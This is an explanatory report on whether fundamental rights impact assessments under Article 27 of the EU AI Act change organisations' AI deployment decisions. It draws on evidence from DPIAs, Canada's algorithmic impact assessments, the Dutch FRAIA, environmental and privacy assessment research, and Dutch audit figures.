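# Do fundamental rights impact assessments for AI deployments change decisions?

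## What the assessments are and what the law requires

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a written study of how an AI system could harm people's rights. The organisation that wants to use the system does the study before first using it. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private firms to carry out a FRIA. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, traces the idea back from the AI Act to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call on companies to find out how their activities affect people's rights.

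There is no direct evidence yet on whether fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) in the EU change what organisations build, buy or use, because no deployer (the law's word for an organisation that uses an AI system) has had to carry one out. The duty begins on 2 December 2027. Until then, the evidence has to come from similar assessments that organisations already carry out: data protection impact assessments across the EU, Canada's algorithmic impact assessments, a Dutch assessment for government algorithms, and decades of environmental and privacy assessment. These are not identical to the FRIA, and the biggest difference is who can reject a project once the assessment is done.

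Suppose a city buys software to speed up its handling of housing benefit. The software scores every application for the likelihood of error or fraud, and caseworkers check the high-scoring applications more closely. The software company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The city is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. If the city's own staff had written the software, the city would be both provider and deployer.

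The AI Act classifies the scoring system as high-risk because of its purpose, not its test results. Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk areas of use, which include decisions on public benefits. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as other examples. It also explains that existing law was not enough because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, a benefits applicant has been unfairly disadvantaged.

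A fundamental right is one of the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as human dignity, the protection of personal data, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and the right to an effective remedy. The city's scores could affect two of these. If single mothers get higher scores than other applicants whose forms are just as accurate, the right at stake is non-discrimination. If a family loses its benefit and no caseworker can explain the score, the family can hardly contest the decision, so its right to an effective remedy is at stake.

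### Article 27 step by step

The duty falls on public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Public services include education, healthcare, social services and housing, according to recital 96 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. Critical infrastructure is exempt, and most private employers are not covered.

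The assessment has six parts, in the wording that RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces. The city might fill them in like this:

1. The deployer's process. The score appears when a caseworker opens a file, and a high score leads to a request for more documents.
2. The period and frequency of use. The city will score every new application for three years.
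3. The people and groups likely to be affected. These are applicants and their households, with single parents and recent migrants as groups to watch.
4. The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information that the provider must supply. Here the false alarms belong, and the weeks without money that follow from them.
5. Human oversight, according to the provider's instructions for use. A caseworker can overrule the score.
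6. The measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

The sixth part covers what the city does once a harm has happened. Apart from human oversight, the list doesn't require the city to reduce a risk before launch, compare the system with an alternative, or argue that the benefits justify the remaining harm. On the wording alone, a city could truthfully report that its system will wrongly flag many single mothers, describe its complaints desk, and have a complete FRIA.

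Lawmakers gave the job to deployers because deployers know the setting and the people in it, and can spot risks the developers did not foresee (recital 93). But the city will probably get its information about error rates from the company that sold it the software. Under recital 96, the city could gather more by involving representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, and Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone.

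Once the city has finished the assessment, it must notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems on the market, of the results by submitting a completed template. The AI Office, the Commission's AI department, has to draw up that template. A deployer may be exempt from notifying if the authority has allowed the system into use by an emergency route, for instance for public security. Article 27 sets no waiting period and doesn't require the authority to reply, approve or refuse, so under this article alone the city could submit the form and start using the system the same day.

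Article 27 does not require the assessment to be published, but national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents from the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in the EU's database of high-risk systems, under Annex VIII to the Act.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment made by the provider. The deployer must update the information if it later "considers" that any of the six elements has changed or gone out of date. The law leaves that judgement to the deployer and sets no fixed date for a review. If the city extends its scores from housing benefit to disability support, its own officials are the first to judge whether the old assessment still fits.

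Article 27 does not forbid a deployer to go ahead after a bad assessment, but other rules may stop it. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. Article 79 lets the authority order corrections or take the system off the market. Data protection and anti-discrimination law apply whatever the FRIA contains. What a city learns from an assessment can therefore trigger duties under these other rules, which gives its officials a reason to look carefully but also an incentive to avoid finding problems.

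The penalty for skipping the assessment will vary by country because Article 99 lets member states set penalties within EU-wide limits. The article's list of infringements that carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not the assessment duty under Article 27.

### The 2026 wording and the dates

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act, including two paragraphs of Article 27, so several copies of the article in circulation are out of date. The official EUR-Lex entry, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives 8 July 2026 as the date of signature and lists the regulation as in force. It took effect on 27 July, three days after publication (the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). These were the first formal amendments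 to the Act since its adoption in June 2024.

Paragraph 4 covers the overlap with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the city will usually have to carry out for the same system. Under the adopted text, a deployer whose DPIA already meets one of the obligations in Article 27 may cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or include those parts in it. The new paragraph 5 requires the AI Office to build this option into its template. Under the old sentence, the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA in such cases. The Mishcon de Reya copy still has the old sentence, and in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* it appears directly after the new one, so a reader can easily take both for current law.

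The practical difference is modest. "Complement" left room to argue that a deployer could omit from the FRIA whatever the DPIA already covered. Under the new wording, the FRIA brings everything together, and a regulator can follow its references. If deployers use the option lazily, however, they may fill the FRIA with paragraphs about data security and storage periods that do not show which families will wrongly lose their benefit.

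The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 27, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union also postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas, the only areas Article 27 covers. According to Recital 40 of the amending regulation, they did so because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late.

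The deadline is later for systems already in use. If the city starts scoring applications before 2 December 2027, the Act will at first apply only if the system's design changes significantly. Because public authorities are the intended users, the company and the city must in any case comply by 2 August 2030. It is not obvious from the text how a duty that applies at first use will work for a system that has by then been running for three years.

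### The draft template

The form that deployers will have to send in exists only as a draft. The European Commission opened it to public comment from 16 November 2026 to 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It follows the structure of Article 27(1), with questions to guide deployers through each part. An accompanying draft notice explains which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. Deployers will have to use the final template, so much of what a FRIA contains in practice will depend on how the AI Office words its questions. The Commission also plans to turn the final template into an automated online tool.

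The European Commission also invited deployers to test the draft template on one of their own systems, and asked them to volunteer by 4 December 2026. If too many volunteer, the AI Office may select for a mix of sectors, uses, sizes and member states. These trials may well produce the first FRIAs on the official form. But organisations that volunteer are hardly typical, and their experience will be better evidence of whether the questions are clear than of what reluctant deployers do with the answers.

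Other templates and guides have no official standing. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out key elements for a model template two years before the Commission published its draft. Mantelero's 2026 note for researchers in EU-funded programmes carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance. Either could help a city think through its benefit scores, but the city would still have to use the AI Office's template to meet its duty to notify.

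### Assessments that organisations already carry out

Since May 2018, Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has required a DPIA before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 35 specifically mentions systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions, so the city would almost certainly owe a DPIA for its scoring system. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights, and set out the measures that will address those risks. Unlike the FRIA's list, these requirements make the city argue that it needs to process the data in this way at all.

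A DPIA can also create an approval point, a moment at which a named person or body can refuse, delay or change a deployment. If the controller assesses the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) as high, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The authority then has eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to give written advice, and it can ban the processing. A controller that rates its residual risk as acceptable does not have to consult the authority.

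Some organisations are already preparing to do both EU assessments at once. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, starts with a single description of the project, the data and the AI system. It then treats the need for a DPIA and a FRIA as separate questions, before covering necessity, proportionality, risks to people and the views of the people whose data the system uses.

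Canada's algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a scored questionnaire for federal departments. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version in force in April 2024, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme must complete the AIA and publish the final results before an automated decision system goes into production. The Directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that departments use to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, so it applies to simple rule-based software as well as machine learning. It does not apply to cities. The AIA assigns each system an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact), which determines the required safeguards. From Level II upwards, the department needs a peer review. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.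 A Level III system also needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Officials must review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) is a guided discussion. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it for the Dutch interior ministry, and it came out in 2021. A mixed team, for example a project leader, a caseworker, a lawyer and a data scientist, works through questions in four parts: why the organisation wants an algorithm, which data and what kind of algorithm it will use, how staff will work with the output, and which fundamental rights are at stake. In the fourth part, the team names the right and judges how seriously the algorithm would interfere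 with it. The team then considers whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the aim outweighs the harm. Article 27 does not require this full proportionality test. The FRAIA began as a voluntary instrument, and nobody outside the team has to approve its conclusions. Dutch public bodies have since piloted it.

### The four side by side

| | Who assesses | When | Who sees the result | Does a bad result forbid deployment? |
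|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRIA (EU AI Act, Article 27) | Deployers that are public bodies or provide public services; users of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance | Before first use, from 2 December 2027; update when the deployer considers it out of date | Market surveillance authority; rights bodies on request; the public gets a summary if the deployer is a public authority | No. Other articles may oblige the deployer to suspend use |
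| DPIA (GDPR, Article 35) | The controller | Before high-risk processing; review when the risk changes | Mostly the controller's own staff; the data protection authority if a high residual risk remains | Not by itself. The authority can ban the processing |
| AIA (Canada) | The federal official in charge of the programme | Before production; review on a schedule and after changes | The public | No. Levels III and IV need approval from above |
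| FRAIA (Netherlands) | A mixed team in the organisation | Before the organisation adopts the algorithm | The organisation itself, unless it chooses to publish | No |

A bad result does not trigger an automatic ban under any of the four assessments. The DPIA and the AIA can involve someone with the power to refuse the system, but whether that person hears of it depends on answers from the organisation that wants to use it. The city rates its own residual risk, and the Canadian department fills in its own questionnaire. An optimistic official can stay below the threshold without breaking any rule in a way that a regulator would easily notice.

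## How to tell whether an assessment changed a decision

An assessment that cannot forbid a system protects people only if someone decides differently because of it. Testing this means comparing the decision with what the same people would have decided without the assessment. Suppose the city drops its benefit-scoring software a month after finishing the DPIA. The DPIA may have exposed the false alarms among single mothers, or the council may have run out of money. The archive would hold a finished DPIA and a cancelled contract in both cases, so those records alone can't show why the city dropped the software.

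A changed decision can take six forms:

| Form | What it could look like in the city | Why outsiders rarely see it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The council cancels the scoring project | Projects that end early often leave no public record, and officials usually have several reasons to cancel |
| Redesigned | The company removes household type from the score | Developers revise software all the time |
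| Narrowed | The city scores only large claims | The broader plan may exist only in early drafts |
| Delayed | The launch moves back six months for more testing | IT projects run late for many reasons |
| Given new safeguards | A second caseworker checks every high score | The safeguard may exist only on paper |
| Never proposed | Officials give up the idea because they expect a bad assessment | There is no project and no document |

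The last form is the hardest to study. If officials dropped every dangerous idea because they feared the assessment, the files would contain only harmless projects, nearly all of them approved, and the assessment requirement would look useless.

Projects that reach an assessment are a biased sample. Organisations that volunteer for a pilot might well have caught the same problems without an assessment. Others begin the assessment only after choosing a supplier and dropping the ideas they had doubts about, so they will rarely cancel anything because of it. That is weak evidence about what an assessment could do while the choice is still open. Researchers who study cancelled AI systems also have a biased sample, because they can count only the cancellations that became public.

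### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose organisations assess 100 AI projects and stop 10 of them, but would have stopped 8 of those 10 anyway because the software was too expensive or did not work. The assessments then stopped only 2 projects out of 100. A minister who announced that one project in ten fails its assessment would make the assessments seem more effective than they were.

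The count can also be too low. Suppose officials dropped 5 more ideas because they expected a bad assessment. Those ideas are not among the 100, so a researcher with perfect records of every assessment would still find 2 changed decisions when the real number is 7. An assessment can even help a bad project go ahead. If one of the 90 surviving projects would have been abandoned without a reassuring document to show the council, the assessment changed that decision too, though not in the way lawmakers intended.

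Suppose 10 of 100 assessed projects end early. Nobody can observe how many would have ended early without an assessment, but a researcher could estimate it from a comparison group of, say, 100 similar projects that nobody assessed. If 8 of those ended early, the gap of two would not show that the assessments had an effect, because with groups this small, chance alone often produces a gap of four in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 8% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 3,200 projects in each group.

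The assessed and unassessed projects would also have to be similar in other respects. If the assessed projects come from unusually careful organisations, the effects of that care will look like effects of the assessment. If a law requires assessment only for the riskiest systems, those systems might have failed more often whether or not they were assessed.

Nobody has run such a comparison for AI systems. Researchers who study environmental assessment have mostly used easier methods. They trace how a plan changed over time or ask the people involved how much the assessment mattered.

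### What US environmental law requires

Environmental impact assessment has the longest record. It began with the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 and has spread to more than 100 countries. Before a US federal agency takes a major action with significant environmental effects, it must write an environmental impact statement that describes the expected effects, any unavoidable harm and the alternatives.

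The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) shows the limits of this duty. The Forest Service had approved the idea of a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in Washington State. Its impact statement was almost 150 pages long and compared five levels of development, from none to 16 lifts for 10,500 skiers. The regional forester concluded that building around the resort could worsen the air and shrink the winter range of the local mule deer. An appeals court ruled that the Service first needed a detailed plan to reduce this harm. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that NEPA forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. The Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd.

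The Court also remarked that NEPA's procedures are "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". It gave no evidence for this, and the facts of the case are ambiguous. The forester did order staff to identify and carry out measures against the harm, which looks like a new safeguard the assessment produced. But the off-site harm depended on what county and state bodies did, and the Court held that the Service did not need assurance that they would act.

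The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, authorised an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. In 2023 an appeals court cancelled the authorisation, partly because the impact statement left out the extra drilling and refining that the railway would make possible. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment by eight votes to none in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). It held that the Board did not have to study separate projects outside its control, and that judges must defer to agencies on the scope and detail of their statements (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025). The Court described NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Orrick, *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction*, 2025).

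By then the railway had been without its authorisation for well over a year, so the duty to assess contributed to a delay. But the delay came from a lawsuit over what the statement left out, not from anything the Board's staff learned while writing it. The appeals court had also found breaches of other laws, so opponents might have delayed the railway even without NEPA.

The ruling also limits how far older American evidence applies to newer assessments. For decades, agencies wrote their statements knowing that a judge might halt the project. Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* welcomes the decision because, it argues, some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a powerful tool to defeat infrastructure projects. The White House council that oversaw NEPA withdrew its rules in February 2025. Similar paperwork may well have less effect without court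 enforcement or central rules.

### What happened to the projects

Wood and Jones (1997), in *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions*, came closest to measuring what would have been decided without an assessment. They studied 40 British planning decisions through documents and interviews with planning officers, developers and consultants, and concluded that environmental assessment had a gradual rather than a revolutionary effect.

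*The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004), a review of such studies, gives the detailed figures. Wood and Jones asked planning officers how much weight the assessment had carried in their recommendations, and 35% answered "substantial" or "considerable". They also asked what would have happened without the assessment. The officer thought the decision would have gone the other way in only one case (3%). In 47% of cases, the officer thought the assessment had made no difference at all to the decision. In the other 50%, the officer thought the decision would have been the same, but the assessment had brought other benefits, such as better information or material for permit conditions.

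The 35% and 3% figures come from the same set of decisions, so they differ because the questions differed. An official can give a document considerable weight and still reach the decision she would have reached without it. Wood and Jones also found that where officers credited the assessment with more than a marginal influence, their summary reports on the proposals did not reflect that influence. *Environmental assessment in the UK planning process*, by Jones, Wood and Dipper, also presented 40 British case studies and reported an overwhelming response that assessment had been of benefit. That is probably true, but it is much easier for an assessment to be of benefit than to change a decision.

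Designs changed far more often than permits did. Developers modified 68% of the projects in Wood and Jones's sample, more often before they published the impact statement than afterwards. In several British studies, the share was between about half and two-thirds. According to Cashmore and colleagues, most of these changes were fine-tuning and rarely affected basics such as location. It is unclear how many the assessment caused, since developers revise their designs anyway.

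Outright refusals were rare. In a 1996 survey by the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Impact Assessment, six of 14 jurisdictions reported rejecting no assessed projects, and the other eight reported rejecting between 1% and 20%.

In a small 1994 study, which Cashmore and colleagues also summarise, two Dutch ministries examined whether each of ten assessments had affected the authorisation decision. The result depended heavily on the type of evidence. The researchers found an effect in 20% of cases using the documents alone, 40% when they also reconstructed the history of each case, and 60% when they relied on what the participants believed. The documents probably miss some real effects, and participants probably remember some that never happened.

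Participants may also have a stake in the answer. In the largest international survey, by Sadler in 1996, 69% of respondents called assessment very or moderately influential, but 170 of the 324 completed questionnaires came from members of the profession's international association. Cashmore and colleagues quote a sceptic's response to such findings: "What else would one expect an emerging profession to state?" Only 16% of respondents in Sadler's survey said that assessment always prevented damage.

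Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that an effective assessment system deters developers from proposing clearly unsound projects, but they concede that this effect would be extremely difficult to measure, so the studies may miss a large part of the benefit. Tinker et al. (2005) point out that many impact statements present their safeguards as non-binding proposals, which achieve something only if an authority monitors and enforces them. Counting the safeguards on paper will therefore overstate the effect.

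Most of these studies are small, European and about thirty years old, but their findings are roughly consistent. In them, the assessments seldom reversed a decision but often altered the details of a project.

### Privacy assessment in two US departments

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is closer to the FRIA, because it concerns systems that handle information about people. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US federal agencies to carry one out before they develop or buy such a system. Guidance from the White House budget office also requires agencies to identify the choices they made "as a result of performing the PIA". If agencies did this honestly, their PIAs would provide the evidence researchers lack about whether assessments change decisions.

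*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compared two departments that both wanted to use radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which a scanner can read without touching them.

The State Department planned to put an RFID chip in every new US passport. Its published privacy impact assessment (PIA) was about a page and a half long. It did not mention RFID or identify any privacy risk, although staff had discussed "skimming", the secret reading of a chip by a stranger, as early as January 2003. The department did not order tests for skimming until February 2005, months after finishing the PIA. After outside criticism, it added shielding material to the passport cover, a locking code and encryption, and the passport launched a year late.

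The passport project was redesigned and delayed even though the department had hardly assessed it. A researcher who checked only whether a privacy impact assessment existed and whether the project changed would have wrongly credited the assessment.

The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry across land borders. It produced two privacy impact assessments, of 8 and 33 pages, which described the system's design, the threats to privacy and the measures against each. The chip held only a number that linked to a database. In February 2007 the department abandoned the plan because the chips could not achieve its main purpose. Government auditors had noted that the technology could not verify that the person leaving was the one who had entered, and tests at five border posts had found it unreliable.

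Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process greatly helped the scrutiny that led to this decision, along with pressure from an advisory committee, Congress and the public. They knew the case well and may be right. But the stated reason for the decision was that the system did not work. In the invented example, the organisations would have stopped some of their 8 projects for the same reason without any assessment.

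The two departments clearly treated the duty differently, and not only on RFID. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told the US Senate that most State Department PIAs were one or two pages long, compared with 25 to 35 at Homeland Security (CDT 2008). Bamberger and Mulligan trace the difference to structure, culture, staff and expertise, but two cases are too few to separate those causes. Homeland Security itself lacked a proper PIA for 76% of the systems that needed one, according to official figures for 2006.

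Wider research on privacy assessment does not fill the gap. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of real-world use, selected from 746 search results. Only four were quantitative, and the reviewers found weaknesses in the methods of the qualitative ones. More than a third of the 45 were first-hand accounts, including some about the in-house procedures of Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone. The most commonly reported benefit was compliance with the law and easier dealings with regulators, while protecting people from harm came third. Four quantitative studies cannot show how often assessments change decisions, and people describing their own employer's procedure have little reason to report that it changed nothing.

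### Thinking or paperwork

Researchers disagree about what an assessment does inside an organisation. On the optimistic account, it changes how officials think. Bamberger and Mulligan report that Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) concluded that NEPA had built environmental values into government, and that environmental concerns were now an official part of every agency's mission. If that is right, reversed decisions are a poor measure of success, because officials who have to write down the consequences of their plans, and expect critics to read them, will start to propose better plans. The changes that British developers made before publishing their impact statements fit this account, as does the evidence on deterrence.

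But the form alone did not bring about the change Taylor described. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, many agencies resisted NEPA at first and adapted after the White House council had issued three sets of increasingly detailed guidelines and judges had begun to halt projects. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, by contrast, deployers send their form to a regulator that does not have to respond.

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that an assessment should make developers at technology firms consider social effects while changes are still easy to make, and should leave a record of their choices and reasons. Selbst suggests that regulators fit the paperwork to "pause points", the moments in development when a firm can readily pass on information. But only the people who build a system know it well enough to assess it. According to the summary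 in the Institute for the Future of Work's *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, firms will therefore always have some discretion, and the rules will work only if they cooperate willingly. A firm that does not want to think about social effects can use that discretion to write an innocuous document.

On the sceptical account, an assessment mainly produces a document that protects the organisation. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, explains how this can happen without anyone lying. An "impact" is a measure that assessors choose to stand in for a harm. In environmental assessment, they estimate how much a project will add to the pollutants in a river, which leaves out the illness or ruined crops that people downstream experience. Our city might measure the number of days until a caseworker first opens a flagged file. It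 could cut that number from 30 to 10 and record a new safeguard, while families waited just as long for their money. The assessment would have changed a decision without reducing the harm.

Metcalf and colleagues also argue that an assessment creates accountability only if its findings go to a body that can demand changes. In US privacy assessment, each agency judges its own work. When nobody outside the agency can object, a finished assessment mainly shows that the agency followed the procedure.

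The two accounts imply different evidence. If staff learned something from the assessment, the files should show dated design changes made before it was final, and staff should be able to say what they changed and why. If the aim was to protect the organisation, the assessment is more likely to date from after the contract, and its safeguards are more likely to have no budget and nobody in charge of them. The passport case fits the sceptical account, because staff knew about skimming but the PIA left it out. Homeland Security fits both accounts, because it had two thorough assessments for one programme but none in order for most of its systems.

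Gwilliam surveyed 58 British planning officers in 2002. Cashmore and colleagues report that 28% of the officers said environmental assessment had a large influence on their decisions, and 67% said it should. The officers may have told Gwilliam what he hoped to hear, since he was researching environmental assessment.

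## Which systems are assessed and which escape

An assessment can change a decision only if somebody starts one. In most regimes, the organisation that wants to use the system decides whether the law requires an assessment, and a regulator sees that judgement only if it checks.

### The tests in EU law

A deployer owes a FRIA only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes.

| Question | Who answers it first | A system that falls outside |
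|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | The provider | A benefit score that officials built entirely from hand-written rules |
| Is its purpose listed in Annex III, outside critical infrastructure? | The provider | A bank's software for detecting financial fraud |
| Is it still high-risk after the exemption in Article 6(3)? | The provider | A tool that sorts incoming letters by type of form |
| Does Article 27 cover this deployer? | The deployer | A supermarket chain that ranks job applicants |

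The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If a city's staff wrote a rule that added ten points to a person's risk score for every recent change of address, the rule could flag recent migrants as unfairly as a trained model would, but the city wouldn't have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment.

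The wording of Annex III is also open to argument. It covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A city that wants to avoid an assessment might claim that its score only picks files for checking and does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. That argument is weak when a high score delays a family's payments, but the city's own lawyers would be the first to judge it.

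Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed purpose can still fall outside the high-risk category. It must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of four things: carry out a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless there is proper human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

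The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or economic situation. The city's score does this, so it stays high-risk. But the company could sell a simpler product that only lists the documents missing from each application, which looks like a narrow procedural task. If caseworkers then investigated the families with the longest lists, the lists would have much the same effect as the score without anyone having written a FRIA.

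The provider itself judges whether its system is high-risk. If it decides the system is not, Article 6(4) requires it to document its reasons before selling the system and to show them to a national authority on request. A city that buys the system has little reason to question a classification that saves it work.

Only some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which produces some odd results. A ministry that ranks job applicants with AI must carry out a FRIA because it is a public body, but a supermarket chain can use the same software on far more applicants without one. A bank needs a FRIA for its credit scoring but usually not for its recruitment software.

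The supermarket almost certainly has to carry out a DPIA, though, because that duty also covers private firms and simple rule-based software, as long as the software processes personal data. Three kinds of processing always count as high-risk: systematic automated evaluation that leads to serious decisions, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

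For everything else, the EU's data protection regulators published nine criteria in 2017: scoring people, automated decisions with serious effects, systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large-scale processing, combined datasets, vulnerable people, new technology, and obstacles to using a right or service. Processing that meets two of them usually requires a DPIA. The city's software meets at least three, since it scores people, many of them are vulnerable, and the score may decide how soon they get help. National authorities also publish lists of processing that always needs a DPIA.

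The DPIA duty is harder to avoid than the FRIA duty because outsiders wrote its checklist, which a regulator or court can later use against the controller. But the controller still applies the checklist itself. If it decides against a DPIA, it should record its reasons, but it doesn't have to send them to anyone.

### What Dutch organisations reported

The fullest count of what organisations do with this freedom comes from *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). The Court asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used and which they had tried out in the previous five years, and all of them answered. Of the 433 systems they reported, 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

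The Court asked whether organisations had made a documented assessment of the risks for each of the 287 systems in use or on trial. Organisations reported an assessment for 132 systems (46%) and none for 81 (28%), and didn't know for the other 74. The headline finding that more than half of the systems had no demonstrable risk assessment therefore includes some that may have been assessed. It seems fair to count them, because an assessment is probably not influencing how an organisation uses a system if nobody there knows whether it exists.

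Organisations that had not made an assessment were not always breaking a rule. Some said they would assess the system once a pilot had shown how it would work, and others said their system handled no personal data. But about a third of the 30 systems that organisations themselves rated as high-risk also had no assessment. Most of the assessments that organisations did make were DPIAs. A few organisations used the FRAIA, and some relied on a quick scan or a business case. The Court did not check the quality of any of them.

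A system without an assessment may still have been reviewed. The government told parliament that the employee insurance agency, UWV, had ended about ten experiments, some of them long ago, because they could not meet UWV's strict conditions or did not produce the intended results (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024). The government did not specify how many ended for each reason, so it is unclear how many UWV stopped because of a risk to people.

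The organisations also rated their own systems under the AI Act. They put 155 in the minimal-risk category, 60 in limited risk and 30 in high risk, and had no rating for 42. Of three organisations that use AI to compare fingerprints, one rated it minimal risk, one limited and one high. The Court notes that they may use the software for different purposes, which could justify different ratings.

A minimal rating brings no further duties under the Act, so organisations have an incentive to choose it. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, the Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, called it a problem that "the government itself must assess the risks" and asked for some form of oversight. The Court relied on what organisations reported without testing it, and did not show that any of them had underrated a system on purpose.

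Only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were in the Algorithm Register, the public list of algorithms that Dutch public bodies use. The state secretary for digitalisation replied that it was hard to say what share was missing, because organisations need not register every system, such as an experiment that never affected the public. Asked about organisations underrating their systems' risks, the state secretary pointed to guidance, webinars, a helpdesk and future supervision under the AI Act, and said that each organisation was responsible for its own classification. When members of parliament asked whether the state secretary could force a department to switch off an undesirable system, the state secretary answered that the role allowed monitoring and coordination.

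Later counts are of algorithms in the register, so they don't show whether more systems now get an assessment. The register held 1,000 algorithms by September 2025, up from 675 in January (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). The state secretary did not think a legal duty to register was needed yet, but had asked the government's internal auditors to check whether the entries were complete and of good quality.

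The closest thing to a follow-up on high-risk systems is the central government's annual report on its operations, the Rijksoverheid's *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*. Ministries registered four high-risk AI systems in 2024 and eight more in 2025, and report that they have finished registering them. The total is 12, compared with 30 in the Court's survey. In July 2025 the justice and asylum ministries alone had published three and had seven left to publish, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025). If they published all seven, and both documents count the same bodies, the other ministries together registered two.

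The published figures don't show whether the drop from 30 to 12 is harmless. The Court's figure included experiments, some of which have probably ended, and agencies that the ministries' count may leave out. But the total would also fall if organisations had moved systems into a lower category.

### Canada's assessments and its AI register

Canadian federal departments decide for themselves whether a system helps make an administrative decision about a client and therefore needs an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The version of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in force in April 2024 exempted systems in test environments and systems that departments had developed or bought before April 2020. An older system could therefore help decide people's cases for years without an AIA.

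In April 2024, five years after the Directive came out, a group of Canadian researchers reported in The Conversation that departments had published only 18 AIAs. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 that August. Canada's Open Government Portal has at least one later AIA, from August 2025, on facial recognition in the passport programme.

In November 2025 the government published its first AI Register, which lists 409 systems from 42 institutions. That is about 19 systems for every AIA in the 2024 count, and it would still be about nine if the number of AIAs had doubled by then.

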